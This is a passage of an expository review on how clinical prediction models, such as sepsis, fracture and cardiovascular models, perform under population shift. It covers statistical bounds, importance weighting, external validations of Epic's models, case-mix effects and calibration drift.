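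One could also use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the 400 type A patients and the 100 type B patients separately. This makes the problem slightly worse for overall sensitivity, because every resample keeps the mix at 80% type A and the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.83.

The separate results are much more useful. They give an interval of 0.87 to 0.93 for type A and 0.30 to 0.50 for type B, and the low figure for type B is a clear warning. If every septic patient at the new hospital has one of these two types, and the model detects each type at the same rate as before, then its sensitivity there must lie between 0.40 and 0.90 whatever the mix, leaving sampling error aside.

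This only works for groups that somebody has identified and recorded. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that training methods that minimise the worst error over a list of known groups do not directly control the error in a group missing from the list. The relevant groups may become fully known only after a model is in use. Intervals for each known group have the same limitation. If the records do not distinguish type B patients from other septic patients, researchers will report 0.80 and have no reason to doubt it.

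### Importance weighting and its conditions

A hospital that knows its own mix of patients can replace the range of 0.40 to 0.90 with a single estimate. Importance weighting gives each test patient a weight equal to the frequency of their type in the target population divided by its frequency in the source population. Type A patients get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and type B patients get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted number of detected patients is 360 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 275 out of 500, which gives the correct sensitivity of 0.55.

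The variance of this estimate is 0.3² × (0.9 × 0.1/400) + 0.7² × (0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.0012, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.62. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the original one because the estimate depends mainly on the 100 type B patients. The hospital would get the same precision by testing the model on about 207 of its own septic patients.

Real patients differ in many characteristics at once, so analysts cannot just count patients of each type. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh recommend combining the source and target patients in one dataset and fitting a model of the probability that a patient with given characteristics comes from the source. Each source patient's weight is the odds that someone with the same characteristics comes from the target. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes this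 weighting as inefficient even when the model behind the weights is correct, and compares it with estimators that also model the prediction error.

Sensitivity is more complicated because it depends on the mix of patients among those with sepsis. The hospital cannot determine this mix directly from the predictor values of everyone admitted. It needs past diagnoses, or it must assume that patients with given predictor values have the same risk of sepsis as in the source population.

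The method depends on two conditions, overlap and stability. Overlap means that every kind of patient in the target population can also occur in the source population. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states this formally as absolute continuity, meaning that anything with zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target. Without overlap, some kinds of target patients would have no source patients to represent them, and calculating their weights would require division by zero.

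Stability means that the outcome has the same relation to the predictors in both populations. In the sepsis example, the model would then find 90% of type A and 40% of type B at the new hospital too. If it finds only 30% of type B, perhaps because doctors there order a key blood test later, the true sensitivity is 0.48, but importance weighting still gives 0.55.

Neither condition can be checked with source data alone. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) explains that overlap can in principle be tested using predictor data from both populations, although this is difficult with many predictors. Testing stability requires outcome data from the target population.

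A wrong assumption can make weighting harmful. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied weighting as a way to train models for a new population. They proved that two problems can look identical in the available data even though weighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Patients of a kind the test set lacks

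Overlap fails completely if the new hospital treats a type of sepsis that the test set does not contain. Suppose 40% of the hospital's septic patients have this type, called type C, and the model finds 80% of the rest. If *c* is the unknown share of type C patients that the model finds, the model's sensitivity at the hospital is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4*c*. Since *c* can be anything from 0 to 1, the sensitivity can be anything from 0.48 to 0.88.

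The same calculation gives a general bound. Let *u* be the share of target patients who belong to unseen groups, and let *m* be the model's performance on everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

(1 − u)m ≤ θ_T ≤ (1 − u)m + u

The width of this range is exactly *u*. More source patients improve the estimate of *m* but do not change *u*. If the 0.80 comes from 500 septic patients, adding its sampling error widens the range to about 0.46 to 0.90. With 5,000 patients it is about 0.47 to 0.89, and with an unlimited number it is still 0.48 to 0.88.

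Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) apply the same logic to treatment effects in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*. They estimate the effect among patients who could have received either treatment, assume the worst for everyone else, and get a range whose width equals the share of patients who could have received only one. They also let analysts treat very rare kinds of patients as absent. This widens the worst-case part but removes some very noisy estimates, so the interval can be narrower overall.

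The bound is informative when the unseen share is small. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 0.70. If 10% of its septic patients have type C, the range is 0.72 to 0.82, so the model meets this requirement even if it misses all of them. With *m* = 0.80, the model is guaranteed to meet it as long as the unseen share is no more than 12.5%.

Doctors may reasonably think the extremes are implausible. If they assume that type C is no harder to detect than type B and no easier than type A, then *c* lies between 0.40 and 0.90 and the sensitivity between 0.64 and 0.84. The narrower range comes entirely from their medical judgement about type C, and the test set contains no evidence for or against that judgement.

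Data on type C patients would narrow the range much further. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that researchers can compare how outcomes relate to patient characteristics only for kinds of patients found in both populations, and that a group unseen in training may require new data and labels. If the hospital verified the diagnosis in 50 type C patients, the part of the range due to type C would shrink from 0.40 to at most about 0.11.

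### Two worlds with the same test data

No statistical method can determine from the source data alone how a model will perform in an unseen population. Consider two hypothetical worlds with the same source population and the same new hospital, where 40% of septic patients have type C. In World 1, the model detects every type C patient, so its sensitivity at the hospital is 0.88. In World 2, it detects none of them, and its sensitivity is 0.48.

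The source population is the same in both worlds, so any given test set is as likely in one as in the other. Any procedure that uses only the test set, whether a bootstrap, a Bayesian model or a neural network, therefore produces the same intervals with the same probabilities in both.

Suppose a procedure's intervals cover the hospital's true sensitivity at least 95% of the time in each world. They can miss 0.88 at most 5% of the time and 0.48 at most 5% of the time, so at least 90% of them contain both values and are therefore at least 0.40 wide. A procedure that usually gives narrower intervals must have less than 95% coverage in at least one of the worlds, however many source patients it uses.

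Predictor data from the new hospital can show that type C exists and how common it is, but they do not show whether the model detects it. Sometimes they do not even reveal a change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes two populations with identical predictor distributions. The relation between predictors and outcomes in the target population could be anything, but an analyst who sees only the predictors would conclude that performance has not changed.

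### The result of Garg and colleagues

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They suppose that an analyst knows exactly how predictors and outcomes are distributed in the source population, and how predictors are distributed in the target population. There is therefore no sampling error, and the analyst lacks only the target population's outcome labels.

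Even then, the analyst cannot in general determine a classifier's accuracy in the target population, meaning the share of patients it puts in the correct category. Garg and colleagues show that the analyst can determine accuracy for every possible classifier if and only if the known distributions and the analyst's assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between predictors and outcomes in the target population.

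If only one relation is possible, the analyst can use it to calculate the error of any classifier. To prove the converse, Garg and colleagues suppose that two relations, P and Q, both fit everything the analyst knows but give different risks for some patients. They construct a classifier that predicts "no disease" where P gives the higher risk and "disease" where P gives the lower risk. This classifier has a higher error under P than under Q, so the analyst cannot determine its error from what they know.

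For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are surgical and half are medical. The risk of sepsis is 0.3 for surgical patients and 0.1 for medical patients under P, and the reverse under Q. The constructed classifier predicts no sepsis for surgical patients and sepsis for medical patients. Its error is (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.60 under P and (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.40 under Q.

The result concerns every possible classifier, so the accuracy of a particular one can be known even when the relation is not. For example, a classifier that predicts no sepsis for anyone has an error of 0.20 under both P and Q. A particular clinical model could also happen to have the same accuracy under both. The result also concerns exact identification, so it does not rule out bounds like the one for type C.

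Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for all kinds of shift. Their example uses two bell curves to contrast covariate shift, where the risk for given predictor values stays the same, with label shift, where the disease becomes more or less common but patients with and without it look the same as before. A single blood test can illustrate the same contrast.

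Suppose that 200 of 1,000 source patients have a disease. The blood test is positive in 160 of them and in 160 of the other 800. A model that predicts disease whenever the test is positive is right for 80% of these patients. At a new hospital, 560 of 1,000 patients test positive, and nobody knows their diagnoses.

Under label shift, 600 of the new patients must have the disease, because 80% of 600 plus 20% of 400 gives the 560 positive tests. The model is still right for 80% of patients. Under covariate shift, half of those who test positive have the disease, as in the source population, and so do about 6% of those who test negative. The model is right for only 69% of patients. Both explanations fit the 560 positive tests, so an analyst needs other information to tell which one applies.

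Weaker assumptions can sometimes be enough. Chen and colleagues propose "sparse joint shift", in which the outcome and a few predictors may change together, but the distribution of the remaining predictors given those variables stays the same. A hospital might have older patients and more sepsis, but the same distribution of blood results among patients of a given age and sepsis status. They prove that predictor data then determine the whole target distribution, provided that the remaining predictors are informative enough. Source data can help to check how informative those predictors are, but cannot show that their distribution given the other variables stayed the same.

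*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) relies on a different assumption. It uses the distribution that is closest to the source while matching chosen statistics of the target, and it states that the problem is ill-posed if the target can differ arbitrarily. Garg and colleagues offer a practical method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled patients and also acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts.

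For models that output a set of possible diagnoses, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends first stating how the source and target populations are assumed to be related. If the shift between them is unrestricted, the missing information has to come from a labelled sample of the target population.

### Worst cases under a limited shift

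An analyst can also assume that the shift stays within some limit and calculate the worst performance possible within it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) finds where the model performs worst among all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the source population. For the sepsis model, if subpopulations are defined by type, the worst case has as many type B patients as possible.

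| Smallest share of the test set allowed | Worst subpopulation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 type A, 100 type B | 0.80 |
| 80% | 300 type A, 100 type B | 0.78 |
| 50% | 150 type A, 100 type B | 0.70 |
| 29% | 43 type A, 100 type B | 0.55 |
| 20% | 100 type B | 0.40 |

The hospital with 70% type B corresponds to the 29% row. An analyst who chose a limit of 50% would report a worst case of 0.70, which is 15 points too high for this hospital. A limit of 20% would be safe, but it might lead the hospital to reject a usable model. The analyst cannot use the 500 test patients to decide which limit is better, and no row includes type C.

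Li and colleagues say the choice should come from domain knowledge. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Alternatively, the analyst can set the worst acceptable performance and find the smallest share for which the model still achieves it. For a required sensitivity of 0.70, that share is 50%. The hospital must then judge whether its own patients resemble a subpopulation that large.

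Subbaswamy and colleagues use a similar method but allow some features to change while others stay fixed. They tested it on a sepsis model developed from emergency department records at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, the rate was 23%. When the worst-case subset contained 39% of the evaluation patients, its rate was also 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the accuracy estimated for that subset and within the estimate's 95% interval.

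This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know that 39% was the relevant share. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here. Only 2.1% of the first hospital's patient visits involved sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 98% of the time. Subbaswamy and colleagues state that the method cannot, for example, use emergency department data to show reliably how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

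*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) has the same restriction. Its method limits the size of the shift through a few adjustable parameters and represents each shift by reweighting the source data, which cannot add a type of patient missing from those data.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, model how patients came to be in the source data, so they do not have to choose a limit. Suppose that income, education and disability affect who attends a hospital. A census gives the joint distribution of income and education in the wider population, but only summary figures for disability. Liu and colleagues weight the source patients by income and education, then assume the least favourable value of disability for each combination of predictors and outcome. This gives an upper bound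 on the model's average loss in the wider population.

The bound requires overlap, so it does not cover type C. It also requires that, given the variables that affect selection, inclusion in the source data is independent of predictors and outcomes. Liu and colleagues provide diagnostic checks for these assumptions, but measuring how much a violation distorts the bound requires knowing the true loss in the target population.

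All these methods limit changes in who the patients are, while others limit changes in the relation between predictors and outcomes. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh multiply the odds of the outcome for given predictor values by a factor e^η and recalculate performance for a range of values of η, where η = 0 means the relation is unchanged. The source data cannot determine η, so they suggest choosing a range that fits the outcome frequencies experts consider plausible in the target population.

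Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, let the odds change by different amounts for different patients, up to a limit γ on the log-odds scale. With γ = 0.2, the odds can be between 0.82 and 1.22 times their source value. If a similar limit applied to the odds of detecting each type of sepsis, the sensitivity at the hospital with 70% type B would lie between 0.51 and 0.59 with γ = 0.2, and between 0.46 and 0.65 with γ = 0.5, before sampling error. Choi and colleagues state that γ "cannot be estimated from target predictions alone".

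Comparing two models can be easier than measuring the error of either one. Suppose a reference model gives a patient a 0.7 probability of survival and a candidate model gives 0.8, while the true probability at the new hospital is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The expected squared error is between 0.21 and 0.25 for the reference and between 0.22 and 0.28 for the candidate. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which model is better. But the true probability is the same for both models. The candidate's error is 0.03 higher if that probability is 0.6 and 0.01 higher if it is 0.7, so the reference is better in either case.

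In simulations, bounding the two errors separately gave ranges about 2.5 times as wide as bounding the difference directly. Choi and colleagues then applied the direct method to two comparisons in breast cancer and one in Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, without using the target patients' outcomes. Whenever the method favoured a model, the outcomes observed later also favoured that model. Its intervals were less reliable when follow-up ended early for many source patients. In simulations where this happened to 70% of them, coverage was 79% to 86% instead of 95%. Choi and colleagues recommend the method for choosing a model provisionally until the hospital has outcomes of its own.

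## How much performance changes between hospitals and over time

Researchers can measure the population gap once they have outcomes from a second population. Published gaps in AUROC range from almost nothing to nearly 0.4, so hospitals cannot safely ignore them, as they could if the gaps were usually 0.01 or 0.02. The gaps have several causes, some of which do not mean that the model has become worse.

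### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUROC, based on data from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The retrospective study covered December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases but still raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations. *From Algorithm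 to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites the 18% figure as an example of how a model can fail in use. In every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 180, of which only about 22 involved sepsis.

The gap of 0.12 between the two intervals is far too large to be sampling error. Much of the difference came from the outcome label. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as septic, and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened.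 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

Because both the population and the question changed, the comparison cannot show how much of the fall to 0.63 came from Michigan's patients. The Michigan question is more useful to a hospital, because an alert helps little after treatment has begun.

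A later comparison of nine networked US hospitals comes closer to isolating the effect of the hospital, because one research team tested the same model at all nine. The model's AUROC was 0.54 at one hospital (interval 0.54 to 0.55, from 233,875 admissions) and 0.72 at another (0.71 to 0.72, from 172,929). Testing the model only at the second hospital would have given a precise estimate that was 0.18 too high for the first.

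Sepsis occurred in about 12% of admissions at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. The proportion of patients with sepsis does not by itself change the AUROC, so a more likely explanation is that the hospitals with more sepsis had sicker patients, in whom sepsis is harder to tell from other serious illness.

### Other Epic models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes the results from the nine hospitals. It covers 22 external studies of Epic's models, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. The table gives its results for the four models of patients' health that had at least three studies each.

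| Epic model | Epic's AUROC (95% interval) | Pooled external AUROC (95% interval) | Lowest and highest external result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.80) | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 (interval only) | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned Readmission | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.51, 0.76 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.71, 0.82 |

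The Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, did about as well on average as Epic had reported. The readmission model did only slightly worse than reported. The End-of-Life Care Index fell short by 0.13, the largest gap relative to the width of its interval. Two of its three external studies included only cancer patients, whose risks of death are probably more alike than those of a general population. Patients with similar risks are harder to rank, which may explain part of the gap.

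Even the Deterioration Index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The readmission model's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76 for general inpatients at three Duke hospitals, but 0.51, about what random scores would give, for 467 Duke patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The confidence interval for those patients, 0.45 to 0.58, is wide because the group is small, but it is still well below the results for general inpatients.

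The interval around a pooled AUROC describes the average across sites and can be much narrower than the range of results at those sites. For the sepsis model, five of the eleven external results lie outside the pooled interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Patel and colleagues therefore warn readers to look at the full range of results. They add that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, so the true averages could be lower than reported.

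Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between populations at the same alert threshold. At a threshold of 45, the End-of-Life Care Index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. In a general population aged 65 or over, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98%.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations were using the new model by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first version.

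*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. All four had fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters using data from their own past patients. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

| Health system | AUROC (95% interval) | Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
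|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 (0.85 to 0.86) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 (0.90 to 0.91) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and two of the four systems got better results than Epic had reported. This is good evidence that a vendor can fix a model that performed poorly at new hospitals. But performance still differed between sites, even after local fine-tuning. The highest AUROC was 0.10 above the lowest, and the bootstrap intervals were 0.01 or 0.02 wide, with no two overlapping.

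Wong and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the patients. Sepsis that begins in the community seems easier to predict than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon contributed patients only from specialist referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and longer stays.

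The share of sepsis cases excluded from the evaluation also differs between sites. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, a sensitivity of 60% becomes about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

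Some of the variation between published results comes from how researchers evaluate the model. At Michigan, the new version's AUROC was 0.82 when they judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. For the first version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A range that wide probably reflects differences in method as well as between hospitals.

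### Models for intensive care

Epic's models may not be typical of clinical models. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn when intensive care patients are about to deteriorate. Only 84 of the studies (15%) tested a model at a hospital that had not supplied data for its development.

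The AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.027 to 0.052. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. Chance could not explain this much variation, although part of it arose because the review combined different outcomes and types of patients.

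Differences in outcome labels were probably not the main cause of this loss in performance. Models that predicted death lost about as much performance as the others, even though death means the same thing at every hospital while sepsis and kidney injury depend on a definition. The difference between the two groups was 0.003, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.019.

The average loss of performance may overstate the effect of changing hospitals. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that had done best in internal validation. The best score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck, so it would tend to fall on any new data. We can also learn little from this sample about most of the world's hospitals. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, supplied data for 70 of the 84 studies, and 36 studies used no other data.

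### Shortcut learning in hip radiographs

A model can do well in its source population by using a feature that merely accompanies the disease there. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A hospital might send emergency patients to one X-ray machine and outpatients to another. Fractures are more common among emergency patients, so a model that recognises the machine can use it to predict fractures without detecting the broken bone.

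In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about three quarters of 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They tested it on the rest, which included 207 images with a fracture. The AUROC for fracture was 0.78, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.81.

Models trained on the same images could also identify the scanner (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). Information about the hospital's processes, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image. A model could therefore detect such shortcuts in the images and use them to predict fracture.

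To test whether the fracture model relied on them, the researchers kept all 207 fracture images and changed the comparison group. They chose images without a fracture from patients who matched the fracture patients on more and more variables. Once the two groups match on a variable, it no longer helps to identify the fractures.

| Comparison images chosen | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
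| To match age and sex | 0.76 |
| To match all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| To match patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58) |

In the last comparison, the model did no better than chance. The original interval of 0.74 to 0.81 may have been accurate for Mount Sinai, but it depended on how the hospital sorted its patients. The model could perform much worse at a hospital that used one scanner for everyone.

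Unlike the scanner, the patient variables will usually predict hip fractures at other hospitals too, because older people who have recently fallen break their hips more often. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age and history counts the same facts twice if they treat the model's output as separate evidence from the image.

Models do not always rely on shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Gale's team had about twice as many training images and four times the fracture rate. They also cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed many irrelevant clues, and kept it at much higher resolution, which preserved fine bone detail. The Australian data offered fewer variables to match on, so the test was less severe. The New York model was also simple and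 was trained on only 572 fracture images, and it may have relied on shortcuts because it could not learn to detect fractures.

### Declines that come from case mix

A narrower case mix can lower the AUROC even if every risk estimate is correct. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a risk of 0.1 and the other half have a risk of 0.5, and a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. Its AUROC is about 0.74. At a second hospital, where the two risks are 0.2 and 0.4, the model's estimates are again all correct, but its AUROC is about 0.62.

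*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) tested 104 published models on patients from 17 clinical trials. The models covered heart failure, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. Some models suited more than one trial, so there were 158 validations in total. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials.

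For each validation, the researchers also calculated the AUROC the model would have had if all its predicted risks had been correct for the trial patients. The median was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects the narrower mix of patients in the trials, and the further drop to 0.64 reflects errors in the models. These medians suggest that case mix caused two thirds of the decline, but they do not all come from the same set of validations. Gulati and colleagues put its share at about half. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* puts it at about one third, which is too low because the paper treats 0.68 as the models' external performance after adjustment for case mix, not as the AUROC they would have had with correct predicted risks.

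The models for acute coronary syndrome generalized better than the overall result suggests. Their median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but a perfectly valid model would have scored only 0.71. Performance was also better when the populations were similar. The median AUROC was 0.67 in the 57 of 158 pairings that clinical experts judged to have no clinically relevant differences between the development and trial patients, and 0.62 in the rest.

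Case mix does not explain the models' poor calibration. The median calibration slope was 0.64 instead of the ideal 1, so the predicted risks were typically too extreme. The average error in a predicted risk was about half the outcome rate, so in a trial where 10% of patients had the outcome, a typical model's predictions would be off by about 5 percentage points on average.

Errors of this size can lead to worse decisions than having no model. In 120 of the 132 validations with enough data, for at least one treatment threshold between half and twice the outcome rate, using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This is a strict test because one bad threshold is enough to fail it, and many of those models were useful at other thresholds. When the threshold was set at the outcome rate, using the model did harm in only 10 of the 132 validations.

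The trials enrolled selected patients and were often old, so AUROC would probably fall less at an ordinary hospital than these results suggest. The trials' age may also have added to the calibration errors, because treatments had changed between the development and validation data.

### Drift over time

A model's performance can also change at the hospitals where it was first tested. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes two large examples in which the AUROC stayed stable while calibration got worse.

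EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died, so EuroSCORE overstated the risk by a factor of 1.4. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7.

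Predicted and observed death rates diverged for two reasons. Patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised their predicted risk. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, so fewer patients died, and these improvements may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. Overstating everyone's risk by a similar factor leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, almost unchanged.

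The data include an average of about 29,000 operations a year, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9% to 4.3% for the initial death rate of 4.1%. The final rate of 2.8% is far below that range.

The second example concerns kidney injury that begins in hospital. Davis and colleagues developed several models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on later admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overstated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. This happened with logistic regression and with more flexible algorithms, including random forests and neural networks.

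### The ovarian cancer experiment

Models for diagnosing ovarian cancer are among those that have performed well across hospitals, even when the patients differed greatly. In a study of 17 centres in seven countries, which *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also describes, the AUROCs of several models lay between 0.90 and 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. At the specialist centres, 26% of patients had malignant tumours, compared with 10% at the others.

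Even when models perform this well, the risk they give an individual patient can depend heavily on where and how they were developed. Barreñada and colleagues measured this for ovarian tumours. They set aside 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium, as a test set, then developed thousands of models and compared the risks each gave for those same patients.

Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker called CA125. They varied it in three ways:

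- 33 modelling strategies, which differed in matters such as the choice of algorithm and the handling of continuous predictors
- 6 ways of preparing the data, with different definitions of tumour size and solid tissue and different treatments of missing values
- 3 hospitals as the source of the training patients, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö

Together these make 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. The researchers repeated each scenario with 100 random training samples, which gave 59,400 models, and so 59,400 risk estimates for every test patient, at each training sample size. The sizes were 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. The researchers used synthetic data modelled on the real patients because the hospitals did not have enough real ones.

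For each test patient, they took the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. They also counted how often a model's estimate fell on the opposite side of the 10% treatment threshold from most of the others. The table compares the results when only the training sample varied with those when everything varied.

| Training patients | Mean 95% range, sample only | Mean 95% range, all sources | Models disagreeing with the majority, sample only | Models disagreeing with the majority, all sources |
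|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling alone made a patient's estimated risk vary by 0.04 on average, so a team that considered only sampling might conclude that little uncertainty remained. The other choices made the estimate vary by 0.39. For at least one patient, the estimates spanned nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

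The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, whether or not the modelling choices and hospitals varied. But with 10,000 training patients, the AUROCs of individual models ranged from 0.92 to 0.93 when only the sample varied, and from 0.83 to 0.98 when the modelling choices and hospitals varied too.

The 0.39 figure combines the effects of modelling choices, data preparation and the source hospital, so it does not show how much the hospital contributed. Some of the 59,400 models were also of no clinical use at the 10% threshold, and a careful team would not have released them. The high rate of cancer, 37%, left more room for estimates to vary than a rare disease would have. But the design also limited the variation, because every model used the same six predictors and the researchers could vary measurements and populations only as far as their existing records allowed. Barreñada and colleagues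 think that, on balance, they have probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

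## The case for prediction intervals across hospitals

A model's results at one hospital are a weak guide to its results at another, but results from many hospitals show how much its performance usually varies. A prediction interval uses that variation to give a range meant to contain the model's performance in one new hospital or setting. Supporters of these intervals, mostly statisticians who study clinical prediction models, want researchers to test each model in many places and report the interval alongside the model's average performance.

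### The objection to the word "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is ever truly validated, because each external validation covers only one place, one period and one way of measuring. Researchers sometimes declare a model valid because the new confidence interval contains the original AUROC, or because the new AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues say these criteria have no scientific basis. The first criterion is also easier to meet in a small study, because a wide interval is more likely to contain the original AUROC.

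Some journals require papers on new models to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues question this rule because it may encourage teams to report only a setting where the model did well.

Performance can vary even when the patients are the same. In one example, eight radiologists read MRI scans of 100 liver cancer patients and judged whether the cancer had invaded small blood vessels. The radiologists' AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. A model that used such a judgement as a predictor would probably perform differently from one department to the next.

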